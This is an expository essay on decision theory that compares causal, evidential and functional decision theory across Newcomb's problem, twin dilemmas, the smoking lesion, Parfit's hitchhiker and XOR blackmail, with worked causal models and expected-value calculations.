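In Eells's model the agent knows her own state of mind, so she learns nothing further about X from her act, and she should take both boxes. Spohn does not dispute that conclusion, but he rejects the model because he sees no need for an obscure X when the decision situation itself can be the common cause.

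In the original smoking story, Spohn would smoke. Suppose instead that the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, independently of smoking. Then one should not have the desire, and a rational person who could avoid it would neither want to smoke nor do so. Spohn cites such cases to show that he remains a causal theorist. He gives correlations no weight unless the agent's own intention causes the correlated event, and every arrow in the reflexive diagram is an ordinary causal arrow.

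The most contestable step is removing A* to recover a conventional diagram containing only the act, A, and the prediction, B. He draws an arrow from A to B, although B happened first. He does not believe in backward causation, and calls this a "shadow arrow" left over from the common cause. His reason for its direction is that the decision causes its effects in the same way whether they come before or after the act, so the timing of B should not matter. If arrows could run only forward in time, an effect of the decision would count in the choice only if it came after the act and so got an arrow from it. An earlier effect would have an arrow into the act, which disappears when the agent sets the act.

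The shadow arrow from A to B is accurate only as shorthand for the effect of setting A*. Read literally, it implies that the prediction would change if a guard forced the agent's hand onto one box, which is false. Spohn's argument therefore depends on whether the agent sets A* early enough for the predictor to detect it.

Spohn admits that this is a weak point, though he thinks it is the only one. In the toxin puzzle the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may first hear of the boxes when she is standing in front of them, with the prediction already made. Spohn suggests that being rational committed her to one box all along, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be like that too. *Unboxing the Concepts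 in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to a causal model instead of using reflexive diagrams.

### A rule already in place

A causal theorist can accept every number above and still take both boxes. She can split the rule, like the decision theory, into R₁, which the agent has when the predictor examines her, and R₂, which the agent has when she chooses. Setting R₁ to one-boxing earns the $990,000, but by the time the agent deliberates, R₁ is as fixed as the contents of the box. She can set at most R₂, and setting it to one-boxing costs her $1,000. All of the gain therefore comes from setting the rule at an earlier time, and none from setting a rule instead of an act.

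Spohn's suggestion about discovery has the same problem. If the agent discovers by deliberating that she was committed to one box all along, that is excellent news, but she has learned the value of R₁, not set it. Causal theorists object to EDT because it treats such news as a reason to act.

A one-boxer has a better answer: causal theorists delete the equation for A even when the agent's character fully determines what she does, so they have little ground to object when someone else deletes the equation for R₁. This shows that do(R₁ = 1) is well defined, but not that an agent should be guided by it. Here the causal theorist has a principled reason to treat the two deletions differently, since the agent's deliberation is among the causes of A but not of R₁.

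Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers people who can set R₁ because they hear about the problem before the prediction. He agrees that they should bind themselves to taking one box if they can. By "binding" he means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. A person who has done this will take one box without deciding to, because at that point she no longer decides anything. On this account, a rational agent may end up one-boxing, but she can never rationally choose to do so at the boxes.

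The remaining proposal is Spohn's, that one should be disposed to take one box before hearing of any predictor. Schwarz reads this as advice to bind oneself in advance, and objects that the benefit depends on which predictors one is likely to meet. In a scenario he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon predicts what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. She leaves the opaque box empty if she predicts one-boxing and puts in the million if she predicts two-boxing. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge, since taking only one gains nothing. If the demon is right 99% of the time, people disposed to one-box in the original problem average $11,000 in the Revenge, and people disposed to two-box average $991,000. Someone who will face exactly one of the two problems, and can choose a disposition now, should become a one-boxer only if the original is at least slightly more likely than the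 Revenge, and Schwarz sees no reason to think it is.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people constantly decide whether to trust one another by judging character, and that trustworthy people benefit from this, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that the people in such cases also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so it is unclear how many of the cases are Newcomb problems. The reader seems right that the two scenarios are not equally likely in ordinary life. But this is an empirical claim, and an agent needs evidence for it before she can say which rule is best.

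The Revenge also shows that "setting the rule" is ambiguous. A rule that covers both problems has an entry for each. In the original, the million depends on the entry for the problem the agent is facing, while in the Revenge it depends on the entry for a problem she isn't facing. A theory that sets only the entry for the present problem never has to weigh the two problems against each other, but a theory that sets the whole rule at once does, which requires information about how often each problem comes up.

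### When one rule matters to another

Computer scientists who study games also draw arrows between decision rules, but their arrows mean something different. In the early 2000s, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs of the variables in a game. Some variables are decisions and some are payoffs, and each decision or payoff belongs to a particular player. Koller and Milch wanted to know which decisions an analyst can solve separately. Benthall and Lujan (2026) restate their answer in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. One decision strategically relies on another if changing only the rule for the second can mean that a rule that was best for the first no longer is.

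*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) has an example with two self-driving taxis from rival companies and two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap. Suppose, with fares invented for the purpose, that the expensive hotel offers $30 of business and the cheap one $20, and that taxis at the same hotel split the money. If both choose at the same moment, taxi A's earnings are:

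| | B goes to the expensive hotel | B goes to the cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the expensive hotel | $15 | $30 |
| A goes to the cheap hotel | $20 | $10 |

A's best rule is to go wherever B does not, so A's decision relies on B's, and by symmetry B's relies on A's. But their choices need not be correlated. If each company tosses its own coin, an observer who knows where A went learns nothing about where B went.

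The psychological twins are the reverse case. Their choices always match, but defecting pays each twin $1,000 more whatever rule the other follows, so neither decision strategically relies on the other. An analyst looking only for strategic reliance would find no connection between the twins and solve the dilemma as two separate problems.

Strategic reliance also differs from causal influence. Benthall and Lujan describe a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Her spending in the first affects how much she can spend in the second. But her best rule for the second period is to spend everything she has left, whatever she spent in the first, so the later decision does not rely on the earlier one. The analyst can solve the second period first and work backwards. The same method works for the taxis if B can see where A has gone before B chooses. B then has a best reply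 to each of A's moves and doesn't need to know A's rule, but A still needs to know how B will reply.

Koller and Milch also found a test that uses only the graph. To check whether A's decision relies on B's, the test adds an imaginary cause of B's decision, representing the choice of B's rule. It then checks whether this cause could still carry information about anything that directly affects A's payoff, given A's act and what A observed. If it could not, A's decision does not rely on B's. If it could, *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains that A's decision relies on B's for at least some choice of payoffs and probabilities. For example, the taxi and prisoner games have the same graph, in which each payoff depends on both acts, and the test shows that reliance is possible in both, but only the taxis' payoffs make one player's best rule depend on the other's.

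The 2023 paper also uses mechanised graphs, in which an arrow runs into a decision rule if and only if that rule strategically relies on the mechanism at the other end. Such an arrow means a player would want to know about that mechanism before choosing a rule. In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, by contrast, an arrow from R_A to M_B means that the prediction mechanism changes when the agent's rule does.

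The predictor in Newcomb's problem connects the two meanings if we treat her as a player who wants to predict correctly. Her best rule is to predict whichever choice the agent's rule produces, so her decision strategically relies on the agent's. The agent's decision does not strategically rely on hers, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever she predicts. If she cannot find out the agent's rule, wanting to know it has no effect, and setting R_A does not change what is in the opaque box. If she can find it out, her prediction follows the rule, and an agent who sets the rule to one-boxing before the examination can expect $990,000.

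## Setting the output of an algorithm

An agent who sets her own decision rule can win the million in Newcomb's problem, but she still defects against her twin, because the twin doesn't observe her rule. To change both players' choices, she needs to set a variable upstream of both. In the shared-function model, that variable is F, the output of the function they both compute. Yudkowsky based timeless decision theory (TDT) on this variable in 2010, and functional decision theory is its successor. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) summarizes functional decision theory as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action". A journal version of the paper appeared in 2020.

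### An agent in her own diagram

TDT adds two things to causal diagrams. It includes a variable for the unknown output of a known computation, as with the two calculators, and the agent treats her own decision as an output of this kind. While deciding, she is unsure what she will do in the same way that she is unsure of 678 × 987 before she multiplies.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Andy, whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the whole experiment, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. As with the calculators, an onlooker who knows Andy's exact state at 7 a.m. still needs F in her diagram, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to the original's.

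Bob, a causal theorist, watches a thousand such games. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob correctly expects it to hold a million. On his own turn, he deletes the arrows into his act and concludes that his choice does not affect the contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Bob can answer that he is using the same diagram for a different question. He was predicting what the other players would find, and now he is asking what his act would cause. If someone asked him what the other players ought to do, he would delete the arrows into their acts too.

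A side bet causes Bob more trouble. Suppose the opaque box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob, who considers his act independent of the prediction, gives himself a 63% chance of a full box. Someone adds a third button that takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if it is. By Bob's figures, the bet gains him $215 on average. In fact the predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and he loses his $100. To avoid this, he has to realize before he chooses that he will take both boxes, and lower his estimate accordingly. A careful causal theorist will do that, but only by keeping a model in which her choice is informative about the box.

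Yudkowsky stresses that anyone can accept the diagram, which only assigns probabilities, and still reject his advice. The advice adds that the agent should evaluate each output the computation might return by how good the world would be if the computation returned it, and then return the best one.

### The formula term by term

In the notation used here, Yudkowsky and Soares define functional decision theory (FDT) as follows:

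```
FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(U | do(F[P, G, x] = a))
```

P is the agent's probability distribution, a ranges over the available acts, and x is what she has observed. (In the problems below she observes nothing relevant, so x drops out.) G is a graph with the usual causal arrows plus arrows from the outputs of functions to whatever depends on them. F[P, G, x], brackets included, is the name of a variable in her model. It stands for the output of this same formula when run on P, G and x.

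The left-hand side is the act the agent chooses, and F[P, G, x] is her model's representation of that act. To decide, she deletes the equation for F in her model and substitutes each possible act in turn. For each act, she traces its effects along the arrows to find what it would be worth, then returns the act worth the most. This is the formula for CDT, except for the variable inside the do( ) and the treatment of x.

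A program can refer to its own complete text, so the model does not have to contain an endless series of copies of itself, each inside the last. Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem to this effect in 1938, and programmers demonstrate it with "quines", programs that print themselves. An English quine is the instruction: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction, although the part in quotation marks is only half of it. An agent can construct the name of her own computation in the same way.

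She can also work out what to do without already knowing what she will do. She only needs to name the variable F, just as a model can include a variable for 6288 + 1048 before anyone has done the sum. Her calculation tries every value of F without looking up the real one.

To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent sets F to 0. This surgery overwrites F, so her earlier beliefs about F make no difference. B changes with F, so she compares the full opaque box she expects with a hypothetical in which it is probably empty. This answers the objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is common, that an agent who knows she one-boxes is 99% sure the opaque box is full and should therefore take the other $1,000 as well.

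An EDT agent has no such protection from her own expectations. In another of their examples, she may take either $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she decided, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is sure that she will decide on the $1. Then she could only end up with the $100 through a cosmic ray, so conditional on taking it she expects to be $900 poorer. She therefore takes the $1, as she believed she would. An FDT agent with the same belief sets F to "take $100", finds that this is worth almost exactly $100, and takes it.

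### The missing "true" operator

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a formula without a graph. F is a mathematical fact, and they wanted an operator, true(φ), that takes any logical sentence φ and returns the probabilities that would hold if φ were true:

```
choose the a that maximises E(U | true(F[P] = a))
```

They admit that it isn't clear how to define this operator. Their illustration is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. Both were open problems when they wrote. A long multiplication shows the difficulty better, because anybody can check the answer:

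```
678 × 900 = 610,200
678 ×  80 =  54,240
678 ×   7 =   4,746
    total = 669,186
```

Suppose that 678 × 987 were 669,168, which is 18 less. One of the rows in the long multiplication might be smaller. If it is the last row, then 8 × 7 no longer ends in 6, and every other calculation that uses 8 × 7 goes wrong too. Or the rows might be the same but add up to something else, in which case the rules of addition have changed. We can't choose between these by logic alone, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

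Conditional probability doesn't help either. Once the agent has done the multiplication, the false sentence has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Before that, she can condition on either answer. Some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of FDT, which would condition on F = a and need no surgery, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody has defined probabilities conditional on false logical sentences.

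The modeller decides what an intervention changes by choosing which arrows to draw in the graph. Suppose the modeller draws arrows from the product to the screens in Mongolia and on Neptune, but none to the three rows. Then do(F = 669,168) puts the new number on both screens and leaves the rows alone. The rows no longer add up to the product, but the model has no equation for that sum. If a third calculator multiplies 987 by 678, in the opposite order, its screen changes only if the modeller has drawn an arrow to it.

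The intervention is therefore exactly as well defined as the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as an input, just as CDT does with its causal graph. They concede that their version has weaker foundations, because nobody has worked out a method for discovering the extra arrows.

### The arrows behind the verdicts

In Newcomb's problem, F has an arrow to the act and another to the prediction, as in the shared-function model. Setting F to one-boxing is worth $990,000 and setting it to two-boxing is worth $11,000, the same figures as for a rule that the predictor can detect, so the agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for an EDT agent who one-boxes, but this is a slip, since they put the chance of a full box at 99%.) Without the arrow from F to B, B would have the same probability under both interventions, and taking both boxes would be better by $1,000.

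Causal theorists object that two-boxing dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance depends on what one holds fixed while the act varies, so it is not a neutral test. They argue that holding the prediction fixed is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If one instead holds fixed the link between prediction and act, one-boxing dominates. They are right that each theory has its own version of dominance, but that gives a causal theorist no reason to adopt theirs.

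In the twin's dilemma, the second arrow from F leads to the twin's act. Setting F to "cooperate" gives the agent $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000. The twin needn't respond to her or even know she exists, as long as both compute F.

In an example from Soares and Levinstein, the best act is dominated by both alternatives. Death, who predicts perfectly, has told the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. Dying on Olympus includes a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

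| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus has a lower payoff than either city wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT permits climbing it. Setting F changes Death's location along with the agent's, so the only outcomes that matter are those where the two are in the same place, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The agent therefore climbs Olympus, where she dies but is $500 better off than she would have been in either city. EDT also recommends climbing.

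In the smoking lesion, by contrast, no arrow runs from F to cancer, so smoking does not raise the agent's risk of cancer. But the lesion is supposed to affect whether people smoke, and it can't do so through F. As Soares and Levinstein explain, F is the output of a fixed function on fixed inputs, so a lesion can no more change it than it can change 678 × 987. The lesion must instead affect which function controls the agent's body.

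Yudkowsky and Soares do this with two sets of preferences. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and people without it value smoking at −$1. The agent can't tell which preferences she has. Let F_S be the output of the decision function with the smoker's preferences, and F_R the output of the function with the other preferences:

```
A := F_S if L = 1, otherwise F_R
C := f_C(L, N_C)
```

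Suppose she does have the smoker's preferences, so that F_S is the variable she sets. Let p be her probability of having the lesion and q her probability that F_R is "smoke":

```
E(U | do(F_S = 1)) = p × 11,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + q × 1,000)
E(U | do(F_S = 0)) = p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + q × 1,000)
```

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, or $500 if p is one half. The $1,000 is multiplied by p because F_S controls what she does only if she has the lesion. Otherwise F_R controls it, and she can do nothing about that.

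In Yudkowsky's earlier treatment, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death from 99% to 89% for carriers of the gene and from 11% to 8% for everyone else. In his model, all carriers run one decision procedure and all non-carriers run another, which avoids gum. A carrier who thinks she would probably not have the gene if she avoided gum is imagining that her procedure returns "avoid" for her and "chew" for every other carrier. If it returned "avoid" for all of them, nobody would chew gum, so avoiding it would not be evidence of lacking the gene, and more carriers would die.

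Soares and Levinstein then take a harder case from James Joyce. An assassin can shoot at a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. One person in five has a lesion that strengthens the nerve but makes the hands shake. Carriers shoot 80% of the time and always miss; other people shoot 10% of the time and always hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and the expected value conditional on shooting is about −17. A CDT agent who follows Joyce's procedure ends up undecided. As she becomes more inclined to shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, until her confidence reaches 25% and the expected value of shooting is exactly 0.

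In one way of completing the story for FDT, the agent's wiring makes her shoot or abstain automatically with probability y, and otherwise she does whatever F returns. The lesion makes her hands shake and also affects the wiring, but it has no effect on F. Setting F to "shoot" is then worth:

```
(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − y)
```

So she shoots. Soares and Levinstein grant that agents who shoot may end up worse off on average than agents who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers make the same excuse when they leave with $1,000. FDT's excuse is better than theirs only if it is correct to draw an arrow in the graph from F to the prediction and none from F to the lesion.

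The direction of one arrow can reverse the advice. In an example by Andy Egan, pressing a button kills all psychopaths. The agent would like to be rid of them, but she thinks that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath partly consists in what one would do in such situations. This puts an arrow from F to psychopathy, and she refrains. They acknowledge that one could also treat psychopathy like the assassin's lesion, as a condition that partly controls what people do. F then has no effect on whether she is a psychopath, and she should press if she thinks she is unlikely enough to be one.

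### Three copies and a button

Unlike the twin's dilemma, the example in the forum post *Operationalizing FDT* involves no conflict of interest, so an advantage for FDT there would not come from making people less selfish. Someone runs three deterministic copies of an agent in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a button or do nothing. The agent loses $1 for each copy that presses and receives $1,000 if at least two of them do.

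A copy who sets only her own act takes the other two as given. They are identical and deterministic, so either both press or neither does:

| | This copy presses | This copy abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The other two abstain | −$1 | $0 |
| The other two press | $997 | $998 |

Her press never affects whether the prize is paid. It costs $1 in either row, so she doesn't press. Neither do the others, and the agent gets nothing. An agent who sets F compares $997 from three presses with $0 from none, and presses. Three different people who pooled their money could do slightly better by having only two of them press, but identical copies can't act differently from one another.

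The post also describes a variant in which pressing is free. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press and loses $1 if exactly one does. Exactly one press is impossible, since the copies all do the same thing. But a single copy's act makes a difference only in that outcome, so a CDT agent who assigns any probability to the others abstaining will also abstain to avoid the $1 loss.

Someone replied to the post that CDT can endorse the best policy if the copies may randomise. Commenters worked out that, for a prize of $5, the best policy is for each copy to press with probability 88.73%, which yields $2.16 on average. If a copy expects the other two to follow this policy, there is a 20% chance that exactly one of them presses, in which case her own press wins the $5. Pressing is therefore worth $1 to her, which is what it costs, so she is indifferent and has no reason to depart from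 the policy. With the original prize of $1,000, the same calculation gives a probability of about 99.95% and an average payoff less than a tenth of a cent above $997.

The reply shows that CDT permits the good outcome, but not that CDT leads to it. A copy who expects the others to abstain loses $1 by pressing, so never pressing is also a stable policy, and a more robust one, as the person who made the reply pointed out. The reply also doesn't apply to deterministic agents, which the post stipulated. A little doubt would work just as well, since a causal agent would press if she thought there was more than one chance in a thousand that the other two copies would act differently from each other.

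Yudkowsky and Soares give a related example with ten voters. Voting costs each of them $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Setting a shared F to "vote" gives each voter $999,000. A CDT agent would also vote if she thought there was more than a one in a thousand chance that the other nine would all vote. But if all ten know that everyone in the group follows CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares expect none of them to vote, unless something has already convinced them that the rest will. CDT's only problem here is that it doesn't give the voters even that much confidence in each other. In the example with three copies, a CDT agent has no reason to press, however confident she is that the other two will.

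### Another procedure or another output

FDT requires an agent to ask what would happen if her function returned something other than its actual output. This is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true. It seems she could easily avoid it by asking "What if I used a different procedure?", since people do change how they make decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory that asks this question. The agent's actual function, d, goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do if she ran each of them, and then imitates the best. In Newcomb's problem, let K be the output of whichever function she is running and F_d the output of d:

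```
A := K
B := F_d if N_B = 0, otherwise 1 − F_d
```

The predictor studied d, so if the agent supposes that she runs some other function, she changes K but not the prediction. The best function on the list is therefore one that takes both boxes, and the variant gives the same advice as CDT. To change the prediction as well, she has to suppose that everyone who predicted d did so as if it behaved like the other function. That amounts to supposing that d has an output it doesn't have, which is the same counterpossible as before.

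The agent could suppose that she had used the other function all along, since before the predictor examined her. This is possible, because an official could change people's decision theory at school, or a programmer could write a different file before anyone copies it for the twins. Ordinary causation would then carry the change to both parties. But the method requires an earlier event that affects both. If the two copies arose independently at opposite ends of the universe, the agent has to suppose a separate change in each place, and her only reason for pairing the changes is that both systems compute the same function. She no longer has to suppose something impossible, but she still needs logical dependence to determine which things to change together.

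### Whether CDT faces the same difficulty

One objection to FDT is that the agent seems to think she controls mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents are in the same position in a deterministic world. Physics allows a CDT agent only one act, just as a function has only one output on a given input, but both agents do well by imagining several possibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares use Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between a type, such as the word "the", and its tokens, which are the individual occurrences of that word on a page. A CDT agent sets one token, her own act, while an FDT agent sets the type. They argue that any principled objection to controlling the type applies equally to controlling the token.

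This is true of some objections, such as the complaint that nobody controls what could not have been otherwise, which counts against both theories or neither. But it isn't true of the objection that the hypothetical makes no sense. When a deterministic agent who takes both boxes imagines taking one, her supposition conflicts with the past combined with the laws of nature, but not with logic. There are consistent stories in which she takes one box because her past was slightly different or because a guard pushes her hand, and an experimenter could stage the second. Nobody could stage a world in which 678 × 987 is 669,168. A technician could make a calculator display that number, but the calculator would then be wrong.

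In his earlier paper, Yudkowsky argued that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds more coherently than a causal agent does. In his view, a causal agent facing a simulation of herself imagines a world in which one computation returns two different outputs, and she can see the contradiction while she imagines it. A timeless agent also imagines an impossible world for each act she won't perform, but she doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible. Similarly, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about its being false.

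The contradiction in the causal agent's hypothetical is less clear than Yudkowsky suggests. Two machines that run the same program can give different results if one of them breaks down, so she could be imagining a fault in her own hardware that the simulation doesn't share. Such a fault is unlikely and a strange basis for a choice, but it is possible. FDT also loses part of the excuse he gave for TDT, because an FDT agent still sets F to "take both" to see what would follow, even when she is nearly certain that she will take one box. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes in a footnote that FDT relies on logically impossible suppositions too, and defends them only as more reasonable in the particular cases.

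Yudkowsky and Soares have a better defence, which compares a hypothetical to notes on scratch paper that the agent uses to rank her options and then throws away. The hypothetical doesn't have to describe a possible world, and she doesn't have to believe it. They add that mathematicians reason comfortably about statements that may turn out to be contradictions, and conclude that the remaining difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. But mathematicians who suppose something false usually either don't know it is false or are trying to refute it. Someone who supposes that the square root of 2 is a fraction wants to reach a contradiction, whereas an FDT agent has to stop before she reaches one.

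## Observations that depend on the algorithm's output

An agent who sets the output of her algorithm may already have seen some of the output's effects, because a predictor can work out the output in advance and act on it. When she imagines a different output, she has to decide how to treat these observations. An agent who sets her act by intervention doesn't face this problem, because the act's effects lie in the future.

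### A hitchhiker who has reached town

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to town if she will withdraw money there and pay him. He can't enforce the deal, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will pay, and he leaves her behind if he thinks she won't. Yudkowsky and Soares value the rescue at $1,000,000 and set the payment at $1,000. *Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar published on LessWrong on 13 March 2026, uses the same amounts in thousands of dollars, 1,000 and 1.

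Let F = 1 if her algorithm's output, once she is in town, is to pay. Let T = 1 if the driver takes her there, and let N_T be 1 with probability 1%:

```
F := N_F
T := F if N_T = 0, otherwise 1 − F
A := F if T = 1, otherwise 0
U := 1,000 × T − A
```

She is now in town, so she knows that T = 1. If she holds this fixed, refusing is better:

```
E(U | do(F = 1), T = 1) = 999
E(U | do(F = 0), T = 1) = 1,000
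```

If she forgets it, paying is far better:

```
E(U | do(F = 1)) = 0.99 × 999   = 989.01
E(U | do(F = 0)) = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10
```

The calculation that favours refusing requires the agent to suppose that the driver misjudged her, because under do(F = 0) the only people who reach town are those he misjudged. If the driver is perfect, as in Hebbar's version, nobody with F = 0 reaches town, so the calculation conditions on an impossible event and the value of refusing is undefined. A CDT agent doesn't have this problem, because she sets A and leaves F and the driver's judgement unchanged. She gets 999 for paying and 1,000 for refusing, so she refuses.

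A third calculation is Pearl's usual method for counterfactuals. The agent uses her observation to update her beliefs about the error terms, then changes F and recalculates everything else, including T. If she had been sure that she would pay, her being in town shows that N_T = 0. Setting F to 0 then puts her back in the desert, so she pays. If she had been sure that she would refuse, her being in town shows that the driver erred. With the same error, setting F to 1 puts her back in the desert, so she refuses. With these numbers, she pays unless she was already about 99% sure that she wouldn't. The advice thus depends on her forecast of her own choice, a fault that Yudkowsky and Soares find in EDT.

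### Cutting and forgetting

Hebbar traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in do( ). For a physical act, it makes no difference whether one forgets the values of downstream variables before setting it, since nobody has observed them yet. For F, it does. A modeller can also choose whether to cut the arrows into F or just to condition on F, so there are four possible operators:

| | Keep all observations | Forget variables downstream of F |
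|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into F | refuses to pay the driver | pays |
| Leave the arrows into F | refuses (this is EDT) | pays |

Cutting the arrows into F makes no difference to the hitchhiker, because no other variable in her model affects F. Only forgetting what she has observed makes her pay, unless she committed herself to paying beforehand.

To forget that she is in town, the agent also has to ignore the evidence of it, such as the street lights and the cash machine, while still remembering how the driver's decision depends on F. In a model with four equations, she can do this by leaving T = 1 out of the calculation. It is less clear how she could forget a logical fact she has worked out without also forgetting how it relates to other facts, and Hebbar leaves this question open.

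Hebbar's full proposal goes further and tells the agent never to update on observations at all. The reason is a problem about counting. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. On one popular view, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads whenever she wakes. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can bet on tails, winning $1 if she is right and losing $3 if she is wrong. If she also treats her choice as settling what she does at every waking, she counts the winnings from tails twice:

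```
Her estimate:             2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = +$0.33
Actual average per toss:  1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50
```

If she doesn't update on being awake, she keeps the probability of tails at one half and declines the bet. Hebbar is unhappy with this remedy because reading an answer off a calculator is an observation, so the remedy treats it differently from working out the same answer in one's head.

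### A letter about termites

Forgetting also matters in a case where the agent has nothing to gain by paying. In XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both"), an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known for her honesty, finds out whether it is true. She then sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. Let H = 1 if there are termites, which has probability p, let F = 1 if the agent's algorithm pays on receiving the letter, and let S = 1 if the predictor sends it:

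```
H := N_H
F := N_F
S := 1 if F ≠ H, otherwise 0
A := F if S = 1, otherwise 0
U := −1,000,000 × H − 1,000 × A
```

When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because payment and the letter together imply that the house is sound:

```
E(U | A = 1, S = 1) = −1,000
E(U | A = 0, S = 1) = −1,000,000
```

But F does not appear in the equation for H. Comparing the two outputs without the letter gives:

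```
E(U | do(F = 1)) = −1,000,000 × p − 1,000 × (1 − p)
E(U | do(F = 0)) = −1,000,000 × p
```

A policy of paying costs (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average than refusing, and it doesn't affect whether there are termites. It only affects when the letter comes, since people who pay get it when their houses are sound and people who refuse get it when they have termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

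*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an earlier version with larger stakes. An artificial agent that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's actions from its source code asks it for $100 million on the same terms. The agent loses $100.2 million on average if its rule is to pay and $0.6 million if its rule is to refuse.

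CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay when they receive the termite letter. Soares and Levinstein explain that a CDT agent refuses because the probability of an infestation is the same whether she sets her act to paying or refusing. But the two agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent with termites thinks the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, which would make the perfect predictor wrong. An FDT agent thinks there would have been no letter.

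An agent who sets F but still conditions on the letter will pay, as the EDT agent does, because S = 1 and F = 1 together still imply H = 0. To avoid EDT's mistake, she has to leave the letter out of her calculation. If she does, she refuses whether or not she cuts the arrows into F.

Hebbar uses a logical version of the problem to distinguish the two operators that forget. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money is not logically upstream of dying, so forgetting what is downstream of her choice leaves the connection between them in place. She burns the $10 if she only conditions on her choice, but keeps it if she cuts the arrows into that choice. Hebbar has no firm preference between the operators and doubts that the situation could arise. An agent who never updates on observations could not learn from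 a letter that exactly one of these will happen, and it is hard to see how she could prove it unless burning the money did have some logical influence on her death.

### Letting the observation select the variable

Yudkowsky and Soares handle observations in another way, which they illustrate with a variant of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. The agent's algorithm now has two outputs that matter, F_full for when she sees the million and F_empty for when she doesn't:

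```
B := F_full if N_B = 0, otherwise 1 − F_full
A := F_full if B = 1, otherwise F_empty
U := 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

An agent who sees the million sets F_full, and an agent who sees an empty box sets F_empty. The observation thus determines which variable she sets and does not enter her probabilities. If she would take both boxes on finding one empty, the values are:

```
E(U | do(F_full = 1)) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
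E(U | do(F_full = 0)) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000
```

So she takes one box, even though she can see both prizes. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for this problem also conditions on the box being full, but the sum they compute includes cases where it is empty. If they did condition on the box being full, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, and she would take both. Their method, like Hebbar's, therefore relies on forgetting the observation.

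In ordinary life, this method gives the same advice as updating. Suppose an agent sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The output for cloudy mornings affects only what she does on cloudy mornings, so the best output is whatever works best when it is cloudy. The two methods give different advice only when the output also affects what she observes.

### Predictions that depend on the act

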